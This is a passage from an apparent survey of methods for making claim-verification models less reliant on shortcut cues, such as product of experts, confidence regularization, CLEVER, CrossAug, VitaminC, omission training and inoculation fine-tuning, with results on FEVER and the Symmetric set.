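*Mind the Trade-off* proposes confidence regularization as a way to keep the examples that PoE nearly discards. It first trains an ordinary verifier, the teacher, and records the probability *t*<sub>l</sub> that the teacher gives each label. It then flattens these probabilities according to how well the claim-only model does on the example:

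target for label *l* = *t*<sub>l</sub><sup>1 − *b*<sub>y</sub></sup> / ( sum over all labels *k* of *t*<sub>k</sub><sup>1 − *b*<sub>y</sub></sup> )

A second verifier of the same design trains on these targets instead of the plain labels. Suppose the teacher gives a refuted claim 2% for "supported", 95% for "refuted" and 3% for "not enough information", and the claim-only model gives "refuted" 90%. The targets become about 28%, 42% and 30%. "Refuted" still has the highest target, so the second verifier learns something from the example, but it isn't trained to be certain. If the claim-only model had given "refuted" only 5%, the teacher's 95% would have become 94%.

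The method raised BERT's accuracy from 57.9% to 60.5% on the first version of the Symmetric set and from 64.4% to 66.2% on the second. Its gain was smaller than PoE's on one version and larger on the other. Accuracy on ordinary claims rose slightly, from 85.8% to 86.4%, whereas PoE lowered it.

Some of the benefit may come simply from learning from a teacher's output, even without information about which examples contain a shortcut. In a natural language inference experiment, training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities raised accuracy on a shortcut test from 61.1% to 64.4%, while the full method reached 69.1%.

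### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

A claim-only model can't detect shortcuts that involve the evidence, such as counting the words that the claim and evidence share. Utama and colleagues replaced the claim-only model with their shallow model, the copy of the verifier that is trained on a small sample and takes both texts as input.

They justified this with an experiment on natural language inference. They attached a digit to 30% of the training examples, and in most of these the digit matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT got nearly everything right on a test where the digit always matched and nearly everything wrong on one where it never did. BERT had learned the easy cue first, which suggests that a model stopped early will rely mainly on shortcuts. But a model that has barely trained is also unsure of its answers, so they made several training passes over the same small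 sample until theirs was confident.

The shallow model flags more examples than a claim-only model would, so PoE ignores more of the training data. To limit this, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the shallow model's probabilities during training, which they call annealing. If the probabilities become completely flat, PoE becomes ordinary training. In a test on paraphrases, flattening them completely brought the old mistakes back, so a verifier can still learn a shortcut late in training.

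Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, found a different problem with weak models. The probabilities of the three labels must add up to 1, so if a phrase makes "supported" unlikely, the weak model gives more probability to the other two labels, even when nothing in the text points to them. PoE may then treat an example as easy when it contains no shortcut to the correct label.

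Jeon and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no model, which they call a bias expert, for each label. For instance, one expert decides only whether an example is refuted. On FEVER, yes-or-no models learned the shortcuts faster than a three-label model and were slower to become confident on examples where the shortcuts fail, which is how a weak model in PoE should behave. The method combines the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities and then applies PoE.

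| Method | Symmetric set | FEVER development |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Shallow model, PoE with annealing | 65.8% | 85.9% |
| Shallow model, confidence regularization | 66.1% | 87.9% |
| Bias experts, PoE | 68.1% | 85.6% |

The bias experts gained 5 points without losing any accuracy on ordinary claims. The shallow model gained about 3.

Utama and colleagues' comparison may make the shallow version of PoE look closer to the claim-only version than it is. They list PoE with a claim-only model at 66.2%, close to their own scores. But they took that figure from the original PoE paper, where untreated BERT scored 56.5%, compared with 63.1% in theirs. The claim-only version gained almost 10 points over its baseline, while the shallow version gained 2.7.

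### Hiding the cues from the encoder

The methods above change how much the verifier learns from each example. Adversarial training with a second classifier is instead meant to prevent the verifier from learning the cues at all.

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) tests adversarial training on SNLI, where the second sentence of each pair plays the role of the claim. A second classifier learns to predict the label from that sentence alone. Its gradient, which determines how each layer changes, is reversed in sign before it reaches the encoder, so training improves the classifier while making the encoder less useful to it.

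Accuracy on the ordinary test fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. It also fell on the "hard" part of the test, from 68.0% to 66.3%. The hard part contains the pairs that a model can't solve from the second sentence alone, so a verifier that relied less on cues should have improved there. A second version of the method, which sometimes swapped in an unrelated first sentence during training, reduced accuracy on the hard part to 55.6%. With the same type of network, PoE raised accuracy on the hard part from 68.9% to 73.7% but lowered it on the ordinary test by almost 4 points.

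Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the drop on the hard part to the risk that hiding cues also removes information the full task needs.

Another result suggests that the encoder removed little information. Belinkov and colleagues froze it after training and trained a new classifier on its output. This classifier predicted the label from the second sentence nearly as well as a model trained on that sentence from the start. The encoder had apparently learned to make one classifier fail without removing the cues that another could use. So the method may have failed because it disturbed training rather than because much useful information was lost.

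Hiding may work better on other data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, used one opposing classifier for the news text and another for the evidence. They report improvements in four existing detectors when the training and test data came from different websites or covered different topics. They added the second classifier because evidence can also give the label away, through cues that a claim-only model can't detect. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, BERT's F1 score was 0.641 with only the evidence and 0.653 with both texts.

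### Subtracting the claim at prediction time

*Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does not change how the verifier is trained. Its method, CLEVER, trains an ordinary verifier and a claim-only model separately, then runs both on each new claim and subtracts the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's. "Counterfactual" in the title refers to what the answer would have been if the model had received only the claim.

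Their example is the claim "Shadowhunters did not begin its second season in March 2016". The evidence supports it, since the second season was announced that month but premiered in January 2017. The claim-only model favors "refuted" because of "did not", and the verifier makes the same mistake less strongly. Suppose the verifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.60, the claim-only model gives it 0.90, and both give the rest to "supported". Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's leaves −0.30 for "refuted" and +0.30 for "supported", so the answer changes to "supported", which is correct.

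With two labels, this means choosing the label whose probability rises when the model is given the evidence. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the claim and the evidence list the same states as allowing execution by electric chair, except that one includes Idaho and the other Virginia. The claim-only model gives "supported" a probability of 98%, and the verifier gives it 89%. The evidence moves the verifier's answer in the right direction but not far enough, and the subtraction changes it to "refuted".

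CLEVER raised accuracy on the Symmetric set from 72.1% to 84.7%. In the same experiment, PoE reached 76.4%, or 78.6% with corrected probabilities. The 72.1% accuracy without debiasing is much higher than the usual 56% to 58%, partly because Xu and colleagues left out the claims that lack enough information. Their verifiers choose between two labels, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

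The large gain suggests that the untreated verifier often responded to the evidence, but too weakly to outweigh the claim's wording. On the Symmetric set, a verifier might give "refuted" a probability of 99% when a claim comes with refuting evidence and 85% when the same claim comes with supporting evidence, so it gets the second pair wrong. If the claim-only model gives "refuted" 95%, CLEVER gets both pairs right.

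Xu and colleagues also report a rise from 78.1% to 90.2% on a "hard" set of FEVER claims that a claim-only model labels incorrectly, but the test's design partly guarantees this result. For every claim in the set, the claim-only model gives the correct label a probability below one half. Whenever the verifier is right, it gives that label a probability above one half, so subtracting the same claim-only model's output can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

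On ordinary claims, CLEVER's subtraction can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the claim-only model correctly gives "refuted" 98% and the verifier gives it 97%, the answer becomes "supported" because of a one-point difference that may be due to chance in training. Xu and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the ordinary development claims, where this would probably do the most harm. CLEVER also has to run two models for every claim, while PoE needs only the verifier after training.

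Later methods borrow more from causal inference. *Causal Walk* (2024) uses front-door adjustment to verify claims that need several pieces of evidence. This technique estimates a cause's effect through a measurable intermediate step when something hidden influences both the cause and the outcome.

### A claim that is implausible and also false

All these methods except the shallow model and the bias experts assume that whatever a claim-only model predicts well is a shortcut. Those two make the same assumption about a weak model that also sees the evidence. This assumption works for "did not" in FEVER, where the phrase predicts the label because of how annotators wrote the claims, but it works less well for a claim that seems unlikely even without evidence.

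A claim-only model that has learned roughly when Mozart lived might correctly give "refuted" a probability of 95% for the claim "Mozart ran a marathon in 1995". Pairing the claim with evidence that Mozart died in 1791 still makes a good training example, because it shows that a date of death can refute a claim about a later event.

PoE would make little use of this training example. If the verifier gives "refuted" a probability of 40%, the gradient on that score falls from 0.60 to about 0.04. Focal loss would give the example a weight of 0.0025. Confidence regularization would keep "refuted" as the most probable target by only a small margin. CLEVER could get the claim wrong at prediction time. If the verifier gave "refuted" 93%, slightly less than the claim-only model did, subtracting the claim-only model's output would make "supported" the answer.

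Xu and colleagues found a milder case among CLEVER's errors. The claim that Scandinavia includes the remote Norwegian islands of Svalbard and Jan Mayen contains no obvious cue, and they concluded that the subtraction had removed useful information about the claim.

One defense of these methods is that a verifier should answer from the evidence it receives, since implausible claims are sometimes true. The Symmetric set includes fictional evidence that contradicts what a model may know. A test that Schuster and colleagues ran with word vectors also suggests that world knowledge plays only a small part in FEVER. The assumption probably does more harm with claims that people make in public, where implausibility is often a good reason for doubt.

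A claim-only model's success on an example shows that a verifier could have used the claim's wording, not that it did. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on FEVER. They took the examples that both an ordinary BERT verifier and a claim-only model labeled correctly, about 63% of the validation data. They then removed each claim's words one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the correct label's score in each model. Two people checked samples of the results and largely agreed with the automatic comparison.

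In about a third of these examples, the two models relied on clearly different words. The share was about half when a very small BERT that saw both texts replaced the claim-only model. In one case, the claim-only model relied on the word "only", while the verifier also used the conflict between "film" in one text and "podcast" in the other. PoE would reduce the weight of such an example even though the verifier was already using the evidence. Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that relying on different words doesn't prove good reasoning, since the verifier may have been using another shortcut.

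The mismatch was most common among supported claims and least common among refuted ones, where the verifier mostly relied on the same words as the claim-only model. The assumption therefore fits best for refuted claims with phrases like "did not", where researchers first noticed the problem. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest taking the label into account and reducing the weight of supported examples less.

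## Adding contrastive claims and evidence to the training data

Reweighting and product of experts reduce the influence of claims whose wording gives away the label. Some researchers instead paired such claims with new evidence that changes the label.

### Opposite evidence compared with paraphrase

Suppose a training set contains the claim "The Tolven Bridge did not open in 1931" twice, once with evidence that the bridge opened in 1931 and once with evidence that it opened in 1934. The first pair is refuted and the second is supported. A verifier that ignores the evidence has to give the same answer both times. If it gives "refuted" a probability of *q* and "supported" the rest, its total loss on the two pairs is

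−log *q* − log(1 − *q*)

Without using the evidence, a verifier has its lowest loss, about 1.39, at *q* = 0.5. If it relies on "did not" and sets *q* to 0.9, its loss is about 2.41. A verifier that uses the evidence well can get below 1.39 and approach zero.

A paraphrase keeps the claim's label, so it doesn't create such a conflict. If 83 of 100 claims containing "did not" are refuted, paraphrasing each one once while keeping "did not" makes that 166 of 200, and the phrase predicts the label as well as before. If the paraphrases use "failed to" instead, that phrase appears with the same labels.

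In *CrossAug*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2021) doubled the FEVER training data for BERT verifiers by having the text generator GPT-2 paraphrase every claim. Accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 59.0% on the Symmetric set and fell from 86.2% to 84.3% on ordinary FEVER claims. Randomly swapping words and inserting synonyms instead gave 58.6% on the Symmetric set.

### Swapping words in the claim and the evidence

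CrossAug, Lee and colleagues' method, makes contrastive pairs automatically in two steps. First, a text generator called BART turns a supported claim into a similar false one. Lee and colleagues trained BART on true and false claims that annotators had written for another dataset. In their example, the claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days becomes a claim that it was filmed in less than 10 days.

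In the second step, a program compares the two claims to find the words that changed, here "over 30 days". It looks for the same words in the evidence and replaces them with "less than 10 days". In the original evidence, filming took place over 30 days in Arizona, so the edited evidence supports the false claim and refutes the true one. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives three new training pairs in addition to the original.

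| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 days (original) | Over 30 days (original) | Supported |
| Less than 10 days (new) | Over 30 days (original) | Refuted |
| Over 30 days (original) | Less than 10 days (new) | Refuted |
| Less than 10 days (new) | Less than 10 days (new) | Supported |

These four pairs have the same structure as a group in the Symmetric set, so that set is a targeted test for CrossAug. Lee and colleagues trained each version of their verifier five times and also tried adding only some of the new pairs.

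| Training data or method | Symmetric set | FEVER development |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 58.8% | 86.2% |
| Reweighting | 61.9% | 85.6% |
| Product of experts | 65.3% | 86.5% |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 61.0% | 85.7% |
| CrossAug, new evidence only | 67.1% | 85.9% |
| CrossAug, both | 68.9% | 85.3% |

CrossAug gained 10.1 points with both new claims and new evidence, 8.3 with only new evidence, and 2.2 with only new claims. The argument about the Tolven Bridge gives a reason to expect this difference. With only new claims, every generated claim is labelled "refuted". The generator often makes a claim false by inserting a negation, so these examples can even strengthen the link between negation and "refuted". With only new evidence, the same claim appears in training with both labels.

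CrossAug starts only from supported claims, so its evidence-only version never pairs FEVER's refuted "did not" claims with supporting evidence. The verifier still improved by 8 points, so it probably learned something about comparing a claim with its evidence, beyond unlearning particular phrases.

Product of experts did better here than in the two earlier repetitions, gaining 6.5 points without doing worse on ordinary claims. But it needs a lot of data, perhaps because the claim-only model has to learn the cues first. When Lee and colleagues trained on 2,427 pairs, about 1% of the data, product of experts helped little or not at all on the Symmetric set. A verifier trained with CrossAug on the same 2,427 original pairs scored higher on that set than an ordinary verifier trained on all of FEVER.

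### Where the swap goes wrong

Swapping words works only if the changed words appear in the evidence in the same form. If the claim said "about a month" where the evidence says "over 30 days", the program would find nothing to replace. And if the evidence also gave the first and last days of filming, changing only the length would make the evidence contradict itself.

When the generator rewrites much of a claim, inserting the new words into the evidence sentence often produces nonsense. Lee and colleagues therefore edit the evidence only if the change covers at most three words. For longer changes, they keep only the new claim paired with the original evidence, which is the less useful kind of pair. If the generator returns the claim unchanged, they add nothing.

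These exceptions must have been common, because CrossAug produced only 58 new pairs for every 100 original ones. More than half of FEVER's training claims are supported, so three new pairs for each supported claim would have far outnumbered the originals.

### Evidence from Wikipedia's revision history

Wikipedia's editors often change facts, and the old and new versions of a sentence can then support opposite claims. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay used these edits to build the VitaminC dataset. They collected about 200 million revisions and trained a classifier to pick out sentences whose facts had probably changed. Annotators read 304,671 of these sentences and found a factual change in 107,056.

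A group of 70 English speakers then wrote claims about the changes. Where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. In one revision, an editor updated sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The annotators wrote one claim that sales were less than 5 million and another that they were more than 5 million. They avoided the exact figures so that a verifier couldn't recognize a supported claim just by matching its words to the evidence. Some edits only add a fact, so the old sentence neither supports nor refutes the claim. The pair of that sentence and the claim is labeled "not enough information".

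Real revisions gave 325,724 claim-evidence pairs, but they cover a narrow range of facts. Nearly half of the claims in a sample were about quantities, and about 15% of all the claims were about COVID-19. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay therefore added 163,180 pairs based on FEVER, which deal mostly with people and other named things. Annotators wrote fictional evidence for these pairs, as they had for the Symmetric set. A claim-only model trained on the real revisions scored 50%, no better than always answering "supported".

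The researchers measured the effect on a verifier by showing it FEVER claims with contrasting evidence and counting how often its verdict changed. They mainly used ALBERT, a model similar to BERT but with fewer parameters.

| Training data (ALBERT) | Verdict changed | Symmetric set | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 56% | 81.2% | 95.1% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 62% | 85.7% | 95.6% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 86% | 91.6% | 94.2% |

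Adding MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, helped much less than adding VitaminC. BERT's results were similar to ALBERT's, with its verdict changing in 54% of cases after training on FEVER and in 84% after training on both FEVER and VitaminC. A changed verdict is not always correct, but the higher Symmetric scores suggest that most of the additional changes were. Both measurements test models on the same kind of examples that VitaminC contains.

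VitaminC is much larger than FEVER, so a verifier trained on both might improve just because it sees more examples. To check, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay kept the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted examples and changed only the proportions of the two datasets. The verifier did better on both the Symmetric set and the FEVER 2.0 adversarial set as the share from VitaminC increased.

This rules out quantity alone as the explanation, but VitaminC also covers different topics from FEVER, and its annotators were told to avoid copying words from the evidence. CrossAug's ablation is better evidence that the contrast itself matters, because its claims come from FEVER and only the added pairs vary. VitaminC's advantage is that people wrote and checked its evidence, but that took 70 claim writers and meant reading 300,000 sentences.

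### Claims that depend on several pieces of evidence

CrossAug's word swap assumes that everything worth changing appears in the claim. Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*. The claim is that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART racing season drives a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup. According to one piece of evidence, the rookie was Patrick Carpentier, and according to another, Carpentier drove the Ford Fusion. His name connects the two pieces of evidence but does not appear in the claim. If a program changes the name in only one of them, the evidence no longer supports or refutes the claim.

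Their method, RACE, begins with the evidence, where one model marks the words that matter for the verdict. Rules then replace dates, places and numbers among those words with others from the dataset, or swap the names of people or organizations within the example. RACE applies each replacement to every piece of evidence to preserve the connections between them. It keeps an edit only if a separate verifier finds that the edited evidence refutes the original claim.

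Next, a text generator writes ten new claims based on the edited evidence. Each claim should mention at least one marked name, date or number from every piece of evidence. If the original claim was already refuted, the generator uses the unedited evidence instead. The checking verifier keeps a new claim only if its label differs from the original claim's when both are paired with the original evidence. RACE then picks the remaining claim closest to the original in meaning and in the names it mentions.

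Zhu and colleagues added the results to HoVer, a dataset of claims that need two to four pieces of evidence, and tested the trained verifier on nine datasets. The table gives the change relative to training on HoVer alone. For the last column, a classifier judged how many of the generated claims really had a new label.

| Added to HoVer | Datasets with higher accuracy | Average change in points | New claims with a changed label |
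|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAug | 2 of 9 | −4.4 | 31% |
| ChatGPT's claims | 2 of 9 | −3.2 | 42% |
| RACE, new claims | 7 of 9 | +0.9 | 95% |
| RACE, new claims and edited evidence | 6 of 9 | +0.4 | 95% |

The low rates of changed labels probably explain much of the harm from the first two methods. If a new claim's correct label hasn't changed but the training data give it a different one, the verifier learns from a mistake. The comparison favors RACE somewhat, because RACE had filtered its claims with a similar classifier. But even before this filtering, 84% of its claims had a changed label.

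RACE's gains are small and depend on the text generator. The table shows results with the generator T5-base. With BART instead, accuracy fell on seven of the nine datasets. Lu and Liu (2024), in *Mining the Explainability and Generalization*, later found a similarly small benefit when they used RACE's examples to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on HoVer rose from 80.1% to 81.3%.

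Adding the edited evidence to the original claims did not help RACE overall, improving five of the nine scores and lowering the other four. This seems to conflict with CrossAug's ablation, in which new evidence for an old claim accounted for most of the improvement, but the two experiments used different tests. The Symmetric set measures reliance on the claim's wording, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy across datasets on politics, health, science and Wikipedia, where that reliance is only one of many problems. New evidence may correct that weakness and still bring little improvement elsewhere.

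### Evidence with something missing

A verifier should also detect when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) train verifiers to do this by deleting part of the evidence. One FEVER claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence gives the year as 1935, which refutes the claim. Without "in 1935", the evidence shows only that Dempster discovered it, so the correct label becomes "not enough information".

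Their program removes whole sentences or optional parts of a sentence, such as dates, adjectives and subordinate clauses, so that the remaining text is still grammatical. Some of these deletions don't affect the verdict. To identify the ones that do, the researchers train three verifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and use two of them to label examples for the third. A shortened text enters BERT's training data as "not enough information" only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both give it that label.

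When all three verifiers classified the shortened evidence as insufficient, human annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three classified it as still sufficient, annotators disagreed in 430 of 1,000. The method therefore produces few wrong labels but misses many useful examples.

Atanasova and colleagues also add a distracting sentence that shares many words with the claim. They keep the label unchanged when they append this sentence to the full evidence. They also use the sentence alone as another example of "not enough information", which discourages the verifier from just counting shared words.

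The table shows F1 scores for BERT before and after adding these examples to three training sets. The test with omissions consists of shortened evidence that people had labeled.

| Training set | Test with omissions, before | After | Ordinary test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 59.5 | 67.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| HoVer | 58.2 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| VitaminC | 58.5 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 83.6 |

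The omission scores rose by 8 to 17 points, and scores on ordinary claims rose slightly. VitaminC's contrasting sentences had apparently not taught BERT to notice missing information. Before the treatment, BERT scored no better on VitaminC than on the other two datasets, though each dataset had its own test claims.

Another test paired each claim with evidence for a different claim. BERT trained on FEVER recognized 82.2% of these cases as undecidable before the treatment and 89.5% after it. Results on VitaminC were less consistent, with BERT improving from 70.0% to 80.7% but ALBERT falling from 80.7% to 75.7%.

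Omitting evidence removes only part of the advantage a verifier gets from claim-only cues. A refuted claim containing "did not" stays refuted with full evidence and becomes undecided with shortened evidence, but it is never supported. A verifier could therefore learn to check whether the evidence looks complete and, if so, predict "refuted" from "did not". Preventing this requires pairing the same claim with evidence that supports it.

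### Omission training for language models

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, apply omission to verifiers built on large language models, which may answer from facts they learned before they ever saw a claim. In their method, REAL, each claim appears twice in training. The first time, the verifier receives the whole document and must give the right label and name the sentences that justify it. The second time, those sentences are gone and it must answer "not enough information". The loss adds the two parts:

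−log P(correct label and evidence | claim, full document) − log P("not enough information" | claim, shortened document)

FEVER's annotators did not mark every sentence that could decide a claim, so removing the marked sentences might still leave evidence in the document. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for further evidence and also removed the sentences that at least two of them picked.

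One test of a verifier is to delete the sentences it cites as evidence and run it again. If it relies on those sentences, it should change its verdict, and its accuracy against the original label should fall to nearly zero. Deleting them reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by only 10.8% after ordinary training on FEVER, but by 99.1% after training with REAL. With full evidence, its accuracy was almost the same after ordinary training (96.2%) and after REAL (95.7%).

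Part of this difference comes from the training data. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, so the ordinary verifier had no examples of that answer. Before any training on FEVER, Llama lost 43.8% of its accuracy when the evidence was removed, so the ordinary training had made it much less likely to change its verdict. A verifier trained on all three labels would have been a stronger comparison.

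The new behavior carried over to three datasets on science, climate and COVID-19 that the verifier had not trained on. When the cited sentences were removed, it lost 92% to 96% of its accuracy after REAL, compared with 4% to 10% after ordinary training. On the climate claims, however, its accuracy with full evidence was lower after REAL, at 74.9% compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. The evidence for these claims consists of separate sentences from several sources, and REAL may have made the verifier label such evidence insufficient too often.

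### Language models as writers of training pairs

Language models can now make the kind of edits that CrossAug made by word matching. *ScienceJudge* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models this way to train verifiers that check AI-written scientific text against figures, tables and captions. The original data contained 14,818 supported sentences but only 1,568 with errors. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, what each error had changed relative to the evidence. They sorted the answers into recurring patterns, such as citing the wrong figure or extending a result beyond the experiments. A language model then introduced errors of these kinds into supported sentences, one edit at a time.

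Adding 800 paragraphs with such edits raised the verifier's score from 0.812 to 0.840. The score is the average of an F1 measure and the share of paragraphs in which every sentence has the right label. The verifier learned, for example, to reject a sentence that cites Figure 5 when the evidence is about Figure 4, even if the sentence is otherwise plausible.

Adding more examples did not improve scores further. A version with broader types of edit scored 0.819 with 500 added paragraphs and 0.818 with 2,500, and combining all the versions gave 0.827. These differences are small, and Cai and colleagues chose their models and reported scores on the same development set. They also inspected 100 edited examples and judged 94 clearly valid.

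In this design the claim changes and the evidence stays the same, as in the weaker half of CrossAug. Every edited claim is false, so any pattern in the editing model's output, such as an overused word, becomes a new claim-only cue. For example, the first false claims that a model wrote for *CaseFacts* (2026), a dataset on court decisions, averaged 212 characters and often contained clauses beginning with "unless". A verifier could have recognized them by their length alone, so *CaseFacts* had the model rewrite each one as a short general principle.

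The same risk exists in *SynClaimEval* (2025), which creates undecidable claims about long documents by inserting plausible but unsupported facts into supported claims. The insertions probably make the claims longer. Training a claim-only model is an easy way to find such cues. In *MEVER* (2026), a verifier without access to the evidence scored about 53% on scientific claims and their negations, where guessing would give 50%.

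Generated pairs can also have wrong labels. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) uses Llama to negate claims from scientific papers, but it also pairs true claims with unrelated papers and labels those pairs "refuted". An unrelated paper usually neither supports nor refutes a claim, so a verifier trained on these pairs may learn to treat missing evidence as contrary evidence.

Other work has the language model edit the evidence, which is the kind of change that helped most in CrossAug. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this for natural language inference. Its prompt contains a pair of sentences, a target label, and instructions to change the first sentence as little as possible and leave the second alone. In a claim verifier's training data, the first sentence would be the evidence and the second the claim.

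A language model can rewrite evidence even when the claim and the evidence share no words, but the result doesn't always match the intended label. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write altered evidence for testing verifiers. Three people checked each of 100 examples, and a majority found the label correct in 88. The label was correct in 90% of the examples that replaced a name or other entity and 86% of those that changed the meaning in other ways. If the same error rate held in a training set of 10,000 pairs, about 1,200 would have the wrong label.

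## Fine-tuning on attack examples

CrossAug and VitaminC add tens or hundreds of thousands of contrastive pairs to a verifier's training data. Adversarial fine-tuning instead trains a finished verifier a little longer on only a few hundred attack examples.

### A small dose of the attack

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed this kind of training as a way to find out why a model fails an attack. They fine-tuned models on a small amount of attack data, at most 1,000 examples, then tested them on new examples of the same attack and on their original task.

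If the fine-tuned model handles the attack and still does its original task well, its original training data probably contained too few examples of that kind. If it still fails the attack, the weakness probably lies in the model. If it gets worse at its original task, the attack data conflict with the original data, for instance because they have a different mix of labels.

They tried the test on natural language inference and on question answering.

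| Attack | What the attack adds or changes | Performance on the attack | Performance on the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the second sentence | Gap nearly closed | Unchanged |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the second sentence | Gap nearly closed | Unchanged |
| Spelling | A misspelled word | Little change | Unchanged |
| Numbers | New pairs about quantities | Gap closed | Fell |
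| Question answering | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% of the gap closed | Fell |

The negation attack resembles the problem with "did not" in FEVER. ESIM, the older network that Schuster and colleagues also used, needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap, less than 0.03% as many as in its original training data.

This shows that ESIM could learn to handle the attack, but not that it had learned how negation works. Every example contained the same added phrase, so ESIM could have learned to ignore "and false is not true" while still treating every other "not" as a sign of contradiction.

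The attack with numbers is a clearer case. ESIM closed the whole gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples, surely too few to teach a network arithmetic. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules label 82% of the examples correctly. For instance, 35% of the examples have "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those are labeled "neutral", the counterpart of "not enough information". In the question-answering attack, the misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can do well by ignoring it.

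In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested whether inoculation carries over to slightly different examples of the same problem. They wrote templates that produce pairs such as "lasted more than 7 years" and "lasted more than 2 years", where the first implies the second. BERT could learn such pairs, but it did badly when the training and test examples used different ranges of numbers. The original inoculation test would not have revealed this failure, because it draws training and test examples from the same source.

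A model that still fails after inoculation may be able to learn the pattern from more varied examples. Rozen and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", and it could handle complicated sentences only after training on a fairly wide variety of them. If it had seen only a few hundred similar examples, it might have looked incapable of learning the pattern.

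*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) studied a task close to claim verification, judging statements against tables. Fine-tuning a RoBERTa model on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved its results on further counterfactual examples, but here too results on the original tests got worse.

### Seven hundred Symmetric pairs

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned claim verifiers on the 708 pairs reserved for tuning in the second version of the Symmetric set, then tested them on the other 712. For comparison, they also trained new verifiers on FEVER's training data with the 708 pairs added. The scores are averages over five runs.

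| Training | BERT, Symmetric set | BERT, FEVER | RoBERTa, Symmetric set | RoBERTa, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 74.8% | 86.9% | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| Symmetric pairs merged into FEVER | 79.2% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuning, equal penalty (L2) | 86.7% | 79.9% | 91.0% | 83.1% |
| Fine-tuning, weighted penalty (EWC) | 85.1% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 85.1% |

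Fine-tuning took under two and a half minutes. It raised BERT's score on the Symmetric set by 12 points but lowered its score on ordinary FEVER claims by 8 points.

The 12-point gain is not comparable with the gains from reweighting or product of experts, because those methods never train on Symmetric pairs. Here annotators built the training and test pairs in the same way, so the test shows that BERT learned to handle such pairs, but it is much weaker evidence of how BERT would handle other attacks.

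Part of the gain may come from learning to avoid one label rather than from better reading. BERT chooses among three labels, but "not enough information" is never correct on the Symmetric set. Suppose a verifier gives that answer for 10% of the pairs before this fine-tuning. If fine-tuning teaches it never to do so, it will get about half of those pairs right by guessing between the other two labels, a gain of 5 percentage points. Thorne and Vlachos don't report how often their verifiers gave this answer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

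Merging the pairs into FEVER avoided the loss on ordinary claims, but BERT gained only 4.5 points on the Symmetric set. The new pairs made up less than 1% of the combined data, so they had little influence. RoBERTa gained almost 9 points from merging without losing accuracy on FEVER, compared with a gain of almost 13 from fine-tuning. Merging was arguably the better method for RoBERTa.

### How a verifier forgets a label

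Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model becomes less accurate on its original task after further training on other data. Thorne and Vlachos attribute it here to the Symmetric set having no "not enough information" pairs. Any probability the verifier gives to this label increases its training loss, so it can easily reduce the loss by lowering the label's score for every claim, whatever the evidence.

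This does no harm on the Symmetric set, but a third of FEVER's development claims have the missing label. If BERT's whole 8-point loss came from these claims, its accuracy on them would have fallen by 24 points. We can't check this directly because the paper doesn't report separate scores for each label.

Two other experiments in the paper fit the explanation. Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned ESIM on an attack about antonyms, in which the correct label is always "contradiction". Its accuracy on ordinary natural language inference fell to just above chance because it had learned to always give that answer. When they fine-tuned ESIM on the attack with numbers, in which all three labels are equally common, its accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 75.4%.

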